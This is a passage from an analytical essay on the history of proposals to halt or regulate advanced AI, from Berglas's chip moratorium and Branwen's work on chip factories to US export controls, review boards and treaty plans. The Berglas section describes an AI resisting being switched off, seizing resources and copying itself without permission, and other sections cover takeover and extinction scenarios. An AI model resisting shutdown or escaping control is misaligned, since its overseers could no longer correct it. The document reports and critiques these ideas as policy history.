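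Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion at Manhattan College, read this literature as theology. In *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* (Geraci, 2010), he argued that books by Moravec, Kurzweil and others follow the pattern of ancient Jewish and Christian apocalypses. In those texts, good people suffer in a corrupt world that God will soon replace with a perfect kingdom, where they will live for ever in glorified bodies. In the modern version, people suffer from slow, forgetful and mortal bodies, and the evolution of technology will rescue them by moving their minds into machines. Geraci counted de Garis among the supporting authors and cited his suggestion that the laws of physics might make the rise of artilects inevitable.

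The comparison fits the Cosmists well, and de Garis would probably not have objected, since he called Cosmism a religion himself. It fits his overall forecast less well. Believers in an apocalypse expect the faithful to be saved, but de Garis predicted only war for most people and thought the Cosmists' own artilects might kill them. Geraci wanted readers to recognise the religious roots of such predictions because books like these influence what the public believes and what governments fund. He did not claim that those roots make a prediction false. The comparison helps to explain why people found the scenario gripping, but judging whether it is true requires other evidence.

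De Garis retired in 2010 to study mathematics and physics. Introducing an interview with him, *Hugo de Garis on AI* (Danaylov, 2012), the podcaster Nikola Danaylov reported that de Garis was advising on a Hollywood film and expected "species dominance" to be a mainstream issue by 2014. Newspapers did begin to carry many more warnings about superintelligence in 2014, though mostly from other people.

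### The forecast and events up to 2026

Several of de Garis's predictions have come true. Millions of people talk to machines that improve every year, and many of those people are uneasy about the improvement. The companies that build the machines are rich and powerful. The United States and China compete over AI for military as well as commercial reasons. There are also a few recognisable Cosmists. Richard Sutton, a Canadian computer scientist who shared the 2024 Turing Award, has argued that people should prepare for AI to succeed them rather than resist it.

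De Garis expected engineers to copy the brain with the help of molecular robots, and to evolve the circuits. Instead, companies trained large neural networks on enormous quantities of text, using ordinary chips, and fluent conversation arrived well before useful household robots. His economic forecasts were wild. In the essay for Kurzweil's website, he predicted that within ten to twenty years people would be spending hundreds of trillions of dollars a year on brain-based computers, but the whole world's output in 2021 was only about 100 trillion. In the book, published the same year, he predicted that the industry would be worth more than one trillion dollars by 2020.

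De Garis's theory of the war depends on timing. He used the term "climbing time" for the interval between the first signs of real intelligence in machines and the start of explosive growth. If it lasted less than about five years, he thought, the two camps would have no time to organise and there would be no artilect war, although there might still be a war between artilects and people. He expected the climb to begin no earlier than 2030 and to take at least ten years. If OpenAI's release of the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022 counts as the first sign, the climb started earlier than he expected. By his reasoning, a short climb would make a war between the two camps less likely, but it would not make the human extinction he feared less likely.

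His political forecast has been less accurate so far. American voters have not divided into Terran and Cosmist parties, and supporters of both main parties tell pollsters they worry about AI. Most people who want to stop the development of superintelligence have asked for laws and treaties, or have marched and signed petitions. Many would be content with a moratorium until somebody can show that the machines are safe, an option that de Garis's yes-or-no vote did not include.

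There has been some violence. Kaczynski attacked computer scientists before de Garis published his book, but as part of a campaign against industrial society in general. In November 2025 OpenAI told employees in San Francisco to stay inside their offices because of a reported threat. In April 2026 someone threw a petrol bomb at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, but nobody was hurt. Police arrested a 20-year-old man. Prosecutors also accused him of threatening the company's headquarters and said he had written about AI as a danger to humanity. Groups that campaign for a halt to AI development condemned the attack.

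De Garis had predicted attacks on the heads of AI companies, so the petrol bomb is some evidence for his forecast. But a few disturbed or angry people attack prominent figures in many disputes that never lead to war, and his scenario needs organised movements willing to kill on a large scale. Such attacks also make little sense as a way of preventing superintelligence, because several companies in more than one country are trying to build it. If one of them lost its chief executive, it would appoint another, much as de Garis expected the weapons laboratories to replace their staff.

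## Proposals to stop making faster computers, 2008 to 2012

De Garis feared that if anyone could build an artilect in a basement, a ban would force governments to spy on their citizens. Anthony Berglas, a computer scientist, thought governments could control the chips instead. He called for a moratorium on faster computers in *Artificial Intelligence Will Kill Our Grandchildren (Singularity)* (2008), an essay he revised in January 2012. In 2012, the pseudonymous American essayist Gwern Branwen examined whether regulators could slow the chip industry.

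### Berglas on evolution and AI

Berglas expected an intelligence explosion for much the same reason as Good, which was that an intelligent machine could design better ones. He compared this process to a nuclear chain reaction and contrasted it with aeroplanes, which do not design new aeroplanes.

Berglas relied on evolution to predict what a self-improving machine would want. People descend from ancestors who succeeded in having grandchildren, so they have inherited the impulses that led to this, such as love for their children, fear of death and a willingness to help their own tribe. An AI could copy itself onto any computer, so he thought it would not need children or, therefore, love. It would not need allies either. If it got hold of another computer, it would do better to run itself there than to cooperate with the program already there. Only the drive to survive would remain, because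 in time only the AIs that were good at surviving would be left. He could not see why they would leave even 1 percent of the world's resources to people.

Berglas himself calls the step about survival "very tautological", and it reveals little about what the survivors would be like. Dogs have survived by pleasing people. Companies copy the programs that customers like and drop the rest, so as long as people do the choosing, selection favours useful programs. It would favour ruthless ones once AIs could copy themselves without permission, but by then people would already have lost control, which is the outcome Berglas was trying to prove.

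Berglas's other argument is much better and does not depend on evolution. A machine with almost any goal, even prolonging human life, can pursue it more effectively if it continues to exist and controls plenty of resources, so it might resist being switched off even if nobody had given it the goal of surviving. Berglas added that politicians, companies and armies would give their AIs competitive goals anyway, because they would want to use them to beat each other.

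Berglas knew that some people, like de Garis's Cosmists, would welcome being replaced by AI. He granted that the evolution of people into AI might be "something that could be celebrated rather than avoided", but answered that he loved his two little daughters and that AI meant their death.

### Chips and nuclear fuel

Berglas thought that trying to stop people from writing intelligent programs was like trying to stop the spread of knowledge. He argued that once researchers were close to succeeding, a small team of clever programmers anywhere in the world could finish the work.

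Berglas supported this with an estimate of how short the crucial program might be. The human genome would fit on an audio CD, about 700 megabytes. He took 1.5 percent of it to be genes, guessed that 10 percent of those affect intelligence, and put the difference between human and chimpanzee genes at 1 percent. Multiplying these gives about 0.01 megabytes, or 10,000 characters, roughly four pages of text. He concluded that a few insights might suddenly solve the problem of AI.

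At most, the calculation shows that a human brain can be described briefly as a set of changes to a chimpanzee's. It doesn't show that anyone would find that description quickly, and evolution took millions of years. A child also needs years of experience to become intelligent. Similarly, the program that trains a large language model can be fairly short, but the training takes a vast amount of text and thousands of expensive chips. These requirements weaken Berglas's fear that a small team could build a dangerous AI, and strengthen his case for controlling hardware.

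Berglas wanted governments to make it illegal to build faster chips, to limit the computing power available to any AI. He targeted chips because they are hard to make. Manufacturers need ultra-pure silicon, extremely precise machinery and large teams with many specialties, so nobody can make them in a garage. His precedent was nuclear fuel. He wrote that it is relatively easy to make an atomic bomb with enough plutonium or highly enriched uranium, but much harder to make the fuel, and "that is why we are alive today". He also argued that people would refuse a safe, affordable car that ran on plutonium, however much they disliked the price of petrol, because they would not want plutonium scattered throughout society.

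The comparison with plutonium holds for manufacturing, but plutonium is not a consumer product, and about a billion personal computers were in use by 2008. Berglas was asking people to give up something they already had and did not fear.

Berglas also worried that existing computers might already be powerful enough to be dangerous, in which case a halt to further progress would come too late. Ideally, he wrote, governments would reduce the power of new processors and destroy the existing ones. His example of a safer machine had a 10-megahertz processor and 1 megabyte of memory, which made it about as powerful as an ordinary desktop computer in 1990. He thought this was enough for virtually all the most useful applications, except perhaps games with high-definition graphics, and he asked whether such games were worth the annihilation of humanity. His question understates the sacrifice. A single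 photograph from a 2008 camera would not have fit in the memory, and hospital scanners and weather forecasts need far more computing power than a word processor does.

Berglas called his proposal a moratorium but set no date or condition for ending it. He hoped it would delay annihilation by "a few decades or centuries". The delay would also give researchers more time to work on Friendly AI, a powerful AI designed to benefit people, though he thought that was probably wishful thinking.

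### Ten million slow computers

The problem with Berglas's ceiling is that, by his own figures, 10 million of the permitted computers would together equal a brain. He estimated the brain's power from speech. He thought an ordinary desktop computer could understand speech almost as well as a person, and that the brain regions that do this work take up well over 0.01 percent of the brain. On that estimate, 10,000 desktops should be at least as powerful as a whole brain. The machine he wanted to allow was a thousand times weaker than a desktop, so matching those 10,000 desktops would take 10 million of the permitted machines.

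If governments had replaced all the world's billion personal computers with these machines, there would still have been enough computing power for a hundred brains. Somebody who wanted only one brain could have bought 10 million machines at 10 dollars each, for a total of 100 million dollars, which a large company could easily afford. Berglas mentioned supercomputers and botnets (networks of other people's computers that criminals secretly control) as reasons to think there might already be enough power, but his limit applies to each machine separately. A similar law for plutonium would limit the size of each lump but let people buy as many lumps as they like. Nuclear inspectors count the total instead, and the International Atomic Energy Agency treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb, however many containers it is in.

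For many tasks, 10 million joined computers are less useful than one fast one, because they spend time waiting for each other's results. This is probably not true of the tasks Berglas feared, since the brain is also made of slow parts working at once. By his figures, a neuron fires only about 200 times a second, so a 10-megahertz processor ticks 50,000 times as fast.

A more promising reply is that Berglas may have greatly underestimated the brain's computing power. He also wrote that the brain has about 100 billion neurons, each with about 7,000 connections. If every neuron fired 200 times a second, the connections would carry 1.4 × 10¹⁷ signals a second. Matching that would take about 47 million desktops, each performing 3 billion operations a second, or 47 billion of the permitted machines, far more than anyone could have assembled. The two estimates differ by a factor of nearly 5,000,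 and Berglas admitted that computers and brains are very difficult to compare. But a legislator who believed in the danger would have to plan for the lower estimate, under which the ceiling fails.

The ceiling would still have done some good. Ten million machines need warehouses, cables and a lot of electricity, so inspectors could find them more easily than a single fast computer. But to make use of this, the law would have to limit how many chips an owner may connect. The compute caps proposed since 2023 limit the total in this way.

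Sotala and Yampolskiy reported in 2014 that Berglas had told them he no longer believed it was possible to restrict hardware effectively, or to prevent AGI by any other means. They did not give his reasons.

### Branwen on chip factories

Branwen (2012), in *Slowing Moore's Law*, asked whether an organisation such as a world government could slow the improvement of computers by regulating chip fabs, the factories that make processors, but he did not argue that anyone should try. Slower progress would keep computing expensive, especially for poor countries, and delay economic growth, and he wrote that "poverty kills". Recommending it anyway would require a very solid case, which he said he could not make. He came across Berglas's essay after writing his own.

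He did show that there were few places to regulate. Fewer than 14 companies did most of the world's chip manufacturing, and well-known firms such as AMD and ARM designed chips but owned no factories. The number of manufacturers fell with each generation of technology. Engineers name the generations in nanometres (billionths of a metre), and a smaller figure means that more components fit on a chip. Twenty manufacturers could work at 130 nanometres, by then an old standard, but only five could work at 20 or 22.

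Most companies had dropped out because of the expense. Branwen put the cost of a chip factory, in the prices of the time, at about 1.5 billion dollars in 1998, 2 billion in 2004, 3 billion in 2007 and 5 billion in 2010. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC was building one for more than 9 billion in 2012 and planning another for more than 26 billion. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, cost between 25 and 30 billion in 2012 dollars.

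Branwen quoted a rule that the cost of a fab doubles every three years. In his own figures, the cost a little more than tripled between 1998 and 2010, doubling about every seven years. Under the rule, a fab would have cost 24 billion dollars by 2010. He thought a leading fab might cost over 100 billion dollars, after inflation, sometime in the 2020s or 2030s. He has since added a figure of a little over 32 billion dollars for a TSMC fab due in 2028.

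Still, 32 billion dollars is enough to keep almost everyone out, and the industry is even more concentrated than it was in 2012. TSMC now makes most of the world's most advanced chips. TSMC and its few competitors need machines that use extreme ultraviolet light to print the finest circuits, and for years only the Dutch company ASML has supplied them.

Branwen also thought regulation could not simply drive chip production into small or secret factories. A chip factory may use around 60 megawatts of electricity, and one of Intel's had 400,000 square feet of clean rooms. A criminal can make methamphetamine in a bathroom, but a modern processor is affordable only because a huge factory makes enormous numbers of them. If small factories did appear, their chips would be more expensive and would improve more slowly, which was the aim of the regulation. This answers Kurzweil's warning about underground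 work much better than Joy could, because Joy was also defending a ban on biology and nanotechnology.

When Branwen posted the essay on an online forum in 2012, one reader doubted that higher costs would slow progress much, because he and many others could pay ten times as much for their electronics if they had to. Branwen answered that the most expensive Intel processor he could find at one large retailer cost 1,050 dollars, which suggested that few people would pay much more. He was wrong about AI companies, the buyers who matter most here, which now pay tens of thousands of dollars for a single chip. A tax on chips would deprive schools of computers long before it stopped anyone from building an advanced AI, so regulators would have to ration chips or forbid particular uses of them.

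### Which kind of AI comes first

Branwen warned that slower hardware might change which kind of AI arrives first, and that the change might not be an improvement. One route to a superhuman machine is brain emulation, which means scanning a human brain and simulating it in enough detail for the simulation to think as the person did. The other is to write an AGI from scratch.

Brain emulation needs enormous computing power. The estimates Branwen cited ran from 10¹⁸ to 10⁴³ operations a second, speeds that forecasters expected supercomputers to reach in 2019 and 2111. An AGI written from scratch might need much less, if somebody found efficient methods that evolution had missed. Slower hardware would therefore delay emulation more than it delayed AGI.

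If hardware would otherwise become fast enough for emulation in 2045, a regulation that set hardware back twenty years would postpone emulation to 2065. But if programmers would work out how to write an AGI in 2050, and it could run on the slower machines, AGI would still arrive that year. The regulation would have delayed the first machine mind by five years, and that mind would be entirely artificial instead of an emulated person.

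People disagreed about whether AGI would be worse than emulations. Branwen noted that many thought emulations could be untrustworthy and dangerous. Sotala and Yampolskiy hoped that emulations might help to control AGIs for a time. Berglas had more reason than most to dislike getting AGI instead of emulations, because he feared a mind that had never needed love.

AI has not developed in the way this argument assumes. Nobody has emulated a human brain, and the systems that companies have built from scratch are capable largely because they use vast amounts of computing power. Slower chips would very probably have delayed them. But researchers keep finding ways to get the same results with less computing, so a fixed limit on hardware would restrain them less each year.

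### China and the comparison with nuclear weapons

Branwen thought it very unlikely that China would agree to slow its chip industry. In 2012 all the leading chip factories were in the United States or allied countries, and China's own processors were far behind. But the architect of the Chinese Loongson processor expected to catch up with Intel in about twenty years, after which no agreement would work without China. Branwen wrote that the Chinese government's main task was economic growth, and that it regarded international agreements as part of a system biased against it. It might also claim the right to do what Western countries had done while growing rich. He expected some of this to change by 2040.

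Another forum reader thought Branwen had underestimated the difficulty. Countries had failed to coordinate on carbon emissions, and if some outlawed better chips, the others would see a chance to get ahead. Smuggling would tempt anyone who needed computing power. The reader expected China to ignore the danger and carry on alone even if all the current manufacturers agreed to stop.

Branwen replied that people had once been just as sure that nuclear weapons would spread to almost every country, but fewer than ten have them. He thought Moore's law should be easier to stop than the spread of nuclear weapons. North Korea has built crude bombs by repeating what others did decades ago, but a country trying to keep Moore's law going would have to surpass the world's best technology every couple of years. Branwen compared this to North Korea repeatedly doubling the power of its bombs until they exceeded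 anything the Americans or Russians had built. He asked how many decades China would need to catch up without foreign suppliers.

The reader answered that the obstacle was political, not the difficulty of making chips. The Non-Proliferation Treaty let the five countries that already had nuclear weapons keep them, and those five gained by stopping everyone else from getting them. A halt to Moore's law would immediately disadvantage every country that signed, including those that only buy computers.

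The reader's political argument was stronger, because a treaty is much easier to negotiate when the most powerful countries benefit from it. Branwen was partly right about the engineering. China's largest chipmaker, SMIC, was producing 7-nanometre chips by about 2022, roughly four years after TSMC rather than "decades" later. But SMIC used imported equipment, and the Dutch government has not allowed ASML to sell China its most advanced machines.

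### US export controls since 2022

No government has tried to stop Moore's law. Since October 2022, the United States has tried to keep the best AI chips out of China, but it does so to protect its own lead, and it encourages American companies to build as much computing power as they can. These controls are still the best available test of whether states can decide who gets fast computers.

The first rules had the same defect as Berglas's ceiling. They restricted a chip only if it exceeded limits on both its computing speed and how fast it exchanged data with other chips. Nvidia, which designs most AI chips, responded with versions for China that computed about as fast but exchanged data more slowly. American officials restricted those too in October 2023, but Chinese companies had already bought many. In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that rivalled leading American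 ones, and reported training it on 2,048 of these modified chips.

Later rules covered the buyer as well as the chip. In November 2023, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells' summary, *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports*, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US agency that licenses exports, began to require licences for sales to firms headquartered in China, wherever those firms operate. In guidance of 31 May 2026, BIS (2026) confirmed that this requirement still applied. The agency also allowed data centres that had received chips without a valid licence to keep using them until further notice. Even a government that regards chips as a matter of national security was therefore reluctant to have unlicensed ones switched off, a smaller step than destroying the world's existing processors, as Berglas wanted governments to do.

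The US government has also relaxed the controls. ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026) reports that in December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers, with 25 percent of the proceeds going to the United States. The following month, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption that licences for such chips would be refused with case-by-case review. One condition in the Federal Register is that a product's shipments to China may not exceed half of what its American customers receive. This at least limits the quantity sold, which Berglas's ceiling did not. But the limit rises whenever Americans buy more, and the government has a reason to approve sales because it takes a share of the proceeds.

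The H200 performs about a quadrillion (10¹⁵) simple operations a second, as many as 330,000 of the desktops Berglas had in mind. By his lower estimate of the brain's computing power, one H200 equals more than thirty brains. By his higher estimate, it takes 140 H200s to equal one brain, but a large data centre holds tens of thousands. The hardware he wanted to prevent is therefore already for sale, whichever estimate is right.

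Other chips reached China illegally. In May 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was no evidence of any diversion, and pointed out that one of the company's systems weighs nearly two tonnes. On 3 December 2026 he told a Senate committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it", according to *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (2026). AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) reported that the research firm SemiAnalysis has estimated that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts got into China. That is around a million chips if each needs about 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling and other equipment.

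Chinese companies could also rent chips in other countries and use them over the internet, without importing anything. In November 2026, BIS (2026) announced a rule to close this gap for advanced AI chips, which it calls "super intelligence" chips. Data centres that provide significant computing power to companies based in China now need a licence, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule also requires licences for most sales of these chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because buyers there might pass them on. Operators have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or cut off their Chinese customers. SemiAnalysis has counted $12.58 billion of cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule appeared.

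The export controls have made it harder and more expensive for Chinese companies to get computing power, but smugglers have gotten many chips past them. A worldwide halt of the kind Berglas wanted would in one way be easier to enforce. Smugglers can divert Nvidia's chips because factories legally make millions of them and ship them to dozens of countries. If no factory were allowed to make a faster chip, there would be none to divert, and inspectors could watch a few factories instead of tracking every server around the world. Getting countries to agree to a halt would be much harder. China has responded to the export controls by spending heavily on its own chip factories. The United States could accept the controls because most of the loss fell on a rival, but under a general halt its own companies would lose the most.

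## Review boards and treaties to restrict AI research

Berglas and Branwen considered what governments could do about hardware, while other writers wanted experts to review the research itself and stop whatever looked too dangerous. Between 2004 and 2014, these other writers proposed a federal board, committees like those that oversee medical experiments, and an international treaty.

### Posner's federal board

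In *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004), Richard Posner, a US appeals court judge, proposed a law requiring scientists in dangerous fields to submit their projects to a federal catastrophic-risk assessment board. According to Sotala and Yampolskiy, the board would forbid any project it found to pose an undue risk to human survival. A federal law could bind companies as well as universities, and courts could punish anyone who went ahead with a forbidden project.

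Posner did not think AI needed much of the board's attention yet. The Harvard Crimson quotes his speculation that "superintelligent robots" might "kill us, put us in zoos, or enslave us". But according to *The Big One*, Parson's (2007) long review of the book, Posner quickly set such machines aside because they were decades of research away. He concentrated on asteroids, climate change, bioterrorism and accidents in particle accelerators. He thought governments should gather information about AI in the meantime and leave dedicated efforts for later, so a board that agreed with him would have had no reason to use its power to stop AI research.

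The board would also have needed a way to decide which risks were undue. Posner favoured cost-benefit analysis, and Parson explains how Posner applied it to bioterrorism. Posner supposed that the worst attack would kill 100 million Americans. At $7 million a life that is $700 trillion, which he raised to $1 quadrillion to allow for other harm. The government was spending about $2 billion a year on prevention, which would match the expected loss only if the chance of such an attack were two in a million per year. Posner thought the chance was much higher, so he concluded that the government should do more.

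The same method would easily justify a board for AI. The deaths of all 300 million Americans would count as a loss of about $2 quadrillion, so a board that cost $20 million a year would pay for itself if it reduced the yearly chance of extinction by one in 100 million. But the board couldn't use this calculation to decide which projects to forbid. Parson made a similar complaint about the whole book, saying that its method shows society should do more but not what to do or how much more.

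To judge a project, the board would have to estimate the chance that it ends in disaster. Physicists had tried this for an accelerator at the Brookhaven laboratory that some people feared might turn the Earth into a small ball of exotic matter. The laboratory's assessors put the upper limit on the yearly chance at 1 in 500,000, but under other assumptions it was 1 in 50,000 or 1 in 500 billion. The limit varied by a factor of ten million even though the machine's physics was fairly well understood, so a board could hardly have done better with an AI that nobody knew how to build.

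Reviewers disagreed about whom to trust with such decisions. Mises Daily, a libertarian publication, complained that Posner's answer to every catastrophe was more power for the state, which it considered the greatest danger. Parson accepted that some limits on research might be justified against bioterrorism, but was deeply sceptical that anyone would set them with enough competence and respect for liberty. Posner had also proposed a centre for assessing catastrophic risks. Bayesian Investor Blog (2005) noted that the centre's staff would have an incentive to convince people of the risks in order to justify its existence. The reviewer considered this an advantage, because scientists have the opposite bias about their own work. Stone's *Anti-Prognostication* (2005) pointed out that Posner offered his policies for discussion, not immediate action.

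### Hibbard's regulation without a ban

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, worried about AI more than Posner did but asked for a milder remedy. In 2005 he called for international regulation to ensure that AGIs would value people's long-term well-being. *The Reductionist Apocalypse*, an annotated list of his writings, records his comment that the organisers of a 2006 conference about the Singularity should have included someone who advocated "regulating, but not banning, AI". Hibbard wanted the public to learn about the technology and exercise "collective, democratic control" over it.

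Hibbard's proposal does not specify who would inspect the machines or what would happen to developers who broke the rules. It also comes closer to a ban than he intended. A law requiring every AGI to value human well-being would forbid any that did not, and nobody knew how to check what a machine valued. Until someone found a way, regulators would have had to refuse every AGI or take its developer's word. Hibbard later campaigned mainly for developers to be open about their systems, and wrote in 2016 that he had long considered AI's social and political dangers more serious than its technical ones.

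### Yampolskiy and Fox's review boards

In *Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence*, Yampolskiy and Fox (2014) were willing to support even a complete ban. Roman Yampolskiy was a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, and Joshua Fox was an associate of the Singularity Institute, which studied the dangers of advanced AI. They considered narrow AI, such as a program that sorts mail or checks spelling, "certainly ethical". They thought AGI research was unethical unless careful safety design came first, because an AGI could improve itself and take the resources that people need to live. They added that an AGI modelled on the human mind might suffer, which would make many experiments on it wrong even if they endangered nobody else.

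Yampolskiy and Fox proposed boards of AI experts trained in ethics, who would review each research proposal and decide whether it involved only narrow AI or might lead to AGI. If it might lead to AGI, the board would choose a restriction, "ranging from supervision, to funding limits, to a partial or complete ban". They wanted to encourage research on making AGI safe, as long as its risks were not out of proportion to its benefits.

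Yampolskiy and Fox modeled their proposed AI review boards on institutional review boards, the committees that must approve experiments on people at American universities. Such boards have existed since the 1970s and, as Yampolskiy and Fox admit, have limited formal power to enforce their decisions. They rely heavily on the fact that a university can lose government funding if it ignores the rules. A company that pays for its own AI research has no grant to lose, so the boards would need a law giving them authority over it, and the paper does not propose one.

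Yampolskiy and Fox also cited the 1975 conference at Asilomar, in California, where biologists agreed on safety rules for moving genes between species. The rules required laboratories to contain dangerous organisms and prohibited some experiments, such as cloning pathogens. Scientists have largely obeyed them, despite the temptation to get ahead by cheating. But the biologists at Asilomar had themselves warned about the risks of their work, whereas most AI researchers in 2014 were not worried about AGI. Sotala and Yampolskiy later warned that regulation might fail if researchers saw the rules as a nuisance and the danger as exaggerated.

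An AI board would also have a harder decision than a medical board, which can see from a proposal whether an experiment involves people. The AI board would have to predict where research will lead. Suppose it reviews 10,000 proposals a year, ten of them are steps towards a dangerous AGI, and it classifies 95 percent of each kind correctly. It would catch nine or ten of the dangerous projects and wrongly restrict about 500 harmless ones. Supervising 500 harmless projects might be tolerable, but banning them would soon turn researchers against the board.

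### Wilson's treaty

*Minimizing Global Catastrophic and Existential Risks from Emerging Technologies through International Law* (Wilson, 2013) proposed a single treaty for bioengineering, nanotechnology and AI, the three fields that had alarmed Joy. Governments could add other technologies later without negotiating a new treaty. Grant Wilson was a lawyer at the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a small American research organisation. Sotala and Yampolskiy called his proposal possibly the most detailed plan yet for regulating AGI.

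An international body of experts would make most of the decisions. It would include scientists, lawyers, government officials and representatives of the public from around the world. Wilson compared it to the US Environmental Protection Agency, because it could issue permits, set safety rules and ban a technology. If the experts had "reasonable grounds for concern" that a technology's risk exceeded the acceptable level, they could require every member state to regulate it, or to prohibit it until further research, without proof that it was dangerous. Those who wanted to continue would have to rebut the concern.

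Wilson saw that further research might never reveal the probability of an unprecedented disaster. In such cases, his proposal let the experts order precautions against an "extremely bad worst case scenario" however unlikely it was, provided the precautions were fairly cheap. His example for AI was requiring an approved failsafe in any superintelligent machine that controlled weapons. This is a modest demand, and an odd one if Vinge was right that people could not control such a machine. Wilson also suggested banning a technology until scientists could show how to keep an accident from becoming a global catastrophe.

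Member states could overrule the experts by a majority or two-thirds vote, and would enforce most of the rules in their own territory. Laboratories that did sufficiently dangerous work would have to register, announce certain experiments in advance and open their records to international inspectors. Those that broke safety rules would pay substantial fines, and a government that had failed to regulate them would pay for major damage. States would also have to limit the number of dangerous laboratories to what inspectors could oversee. Like Joy, Wilson wanted scientists to report colleagues who broke the rules, as American lawyers must.

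Wilson also wanted special courts, either in each country or a single international one, with judges who understood science. He had in mind the lawsuits against the Large Hadron Collider, an accelerator near Geneva that a few scientists feared might create a black hole. Courts in several countries rejected the cases, some without considering the danger, and the organisation that ran the collider did its own risk assessment. Wilson's courts would require the developers of some technologies to prove that the risk was acceptable. An international court could also take over enforcement from the experts by issuing injunctions and penalties.

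*How to Create an International Treaty for Emerging Technologies* (Wilson and Baum, 2013) considered who might run such a treaty. The United Nations Environment Programme had experience with several of the technologies, but AI seemed to fall outside its mandate, so Wilson and Baum thought a new international body might be best. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute reported that they also tried to crowdfund promotion of the idea on Indiegogo. Treaties usually begin with governments, and none had taken up this proposal.

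### How each would have handled a self-improving program in 2013

Suppose a university group in 2013 wanted to build a program that rewrites parts of its own code, tests each new version on programming puzzles and keeps the version that scores best. Researchers had been writing simpler programs of this kind for decades, and all of them had stopped improving before they became generally intelligent.

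A review board of the kind Yampolskiy and Fox wanted would first ask whether the project was narrow. Solving puzzles is a narrow task, but the paper lists self-improvement as one of the two abilities that make AGI dangerous. The potential to lead to AGI is also enough for a project to be restricted, so a careful board would probably restrict this one. It might let the group go ahead on a computer with no network connection, provided they limited the running time and stopped if the scores kept climbing.

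A stricter board might require each version of the program to prove that it and its next upgrade are safe, which Yampolskiy and Fox described as the ideal. Nobody could have supplied such a proof, and Yampolskiy and Fox acknowledged that a theorem by the logician Martin Löb might make it impossible. The theorem implies, roughly, that a consistent formal system cannot prove in general that whatever it proves is true. Demanding a proof anyway would in effect ban the project, so the same proposal could receive mild conditions or a complete prohibition, depending on who sat on the board.

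Under Wilson's treaty, the group would probably have continued its work without interference. The experts would have had to find reasonable grounds for concern, and Wilson wrote that AI was "currently nowhere near the level" that could cause a global catastrophe. He thought only bioengineering posed an immediate risk. The experts might still have asked the laboratory to register, or required a cheap precaution such as an off switch, reasoning that nobody could calculate the odds of the worst case.

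If the experts had been more worried than Wilson, they could have ordered every member state to prohibit such programs until further research was done. The AI group would then have had trouble rebutting the concern, because the most informative experiment, running the program, would have been forbidden. Bioengineers can avoid this problem by testing a vaccine before they create the virus it protects against. The AI group could have studied weaker programs, but good behaviour in a weak program is little evidence of how a much more intelligent one would behave. A temporary prohibition could therefore easily have become permanent.

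The review board can restrict a project more quickly, but the treaty applies much more widely. If the same group had worked for a company, it could have avoided a university's board, but it could have avoided the treaty only by moving to a country that had not signed.

### Research abroad and rival states

The sociologist James Hughes objected to bans in a 2007 paper on regulating potentially apocalyptic technologies, arguing that if one country forbids a line of research, the work moves to another. Wilson cited the similar case of Richard Seed, a physicist who wanted to be the first to clone a person and threatened to do it in Mexico or Japan if the United States banned it. Hughes also argued that AI has no clear line between safe and dangerous work. He still wanted national agencies to regulate AI as they had regulated earlier technologies, and to cooperate across borders. Hibbard, who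 also opposed a ban, recommended Hughes's paper.

John McGinnis, a law professor at Northwestern University, went further in 2010 and argued that governments should not try to regulate AGI at all. Like Vinge, he expected a prohibition to fail because rivals would gain by ignoring it. He added that countries could develop AGI in secret much more easily than nuclear weapons. He wanted governments to fund research on safe AI instead.

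Paying for safe AI is a good idea whether or not a ban would work, and it needs no treaty. But it avoids disaster only if the safe projects finish first or everyone else adopts their methods. Officials would also have to decide which projects were safe enough to fund, which is much the same judgement McGinnis did not want regulators to make. A mistake in funding would do less damage to science than a mistake in regulation, since a researcher who is refused a grant can look for money elsewhere.

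The economist James Miller thought a country losing the AI race might launch a nuclear attack to prevent its rival from finishing, even if retaliation would kill most of its own people. He expected most countries to break a treaty restricting AI research because they could easily do so in secret. He saw the same pressure among companies, each of which might take a risk because it expected another to take it first.

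Carl Shulman, who worked on AI risk at the Singularity Institute, gave the best reply in a 2009 paper on arms control. He argued that world leaders might cooperate more than usual because the stakes were so extreme. If an uncontrolled AGI would kill the winners of the race along with the losers, there is little to gain by winning.

Whether a government expects to gain by cheating on a treaty depends on how likely its leaders think it is that their own AGI would destroy everyone. Suppose a government considers destruction ten times as bad as victory would be good, and its rivals are obeying the treaty. If it puts the chance of destruction at 5 percent, it expects to gain by cheating, because a 95 percent chance of winning outweighs a 5 percent chance of a loss ten times as large. If it puts the chance at 20 percent, it expects to lose. The break-even point is one in eleven, or about 9 percent.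 Shulman's argument is therefore strong only for governments that are already frightened. Even a frightened government might cheat if it thought a rival was about to build AGI anyway, since it would then face the danger whatever it did.

Shulman also thought AI could help with inspection. Narrow programs could search the results of surveillance for signs of forbidden work. More capable machines could act as inspectors with access to everything in a country, including its military secrets, if their designers made them unable to report anything except violations. That would remove one of the main reasons governments refuse inspections. (Goertzel's "AI nanny", a machine to watch over the whole world, takes the idea much further.)

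The first part of this plan is now practical, because existing AI systems can read huge numbers of records. The second part is difficult because every government would have to trust the inspector's program, even if a rival had written it. An inspector capable of recognising a hidden AGI might also be close to the kind of machine the treaty forbids. Mark Gubrud, a physicist who coined the term AGI in the 1990s, doubted that automation would help countries cooperate. He thought it would make them more self-reliant and give them less reason to deal with each other.

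The weakest argument against a treaty was that research could continue in secret. Sotala and Yampolskiy replied that advanced research usually takes large investments, which outsiders might detect without mass surveillance. That has been true of AI so far, since the leading systems need data centres that cost billions of dollars.

### Defining AGI in law

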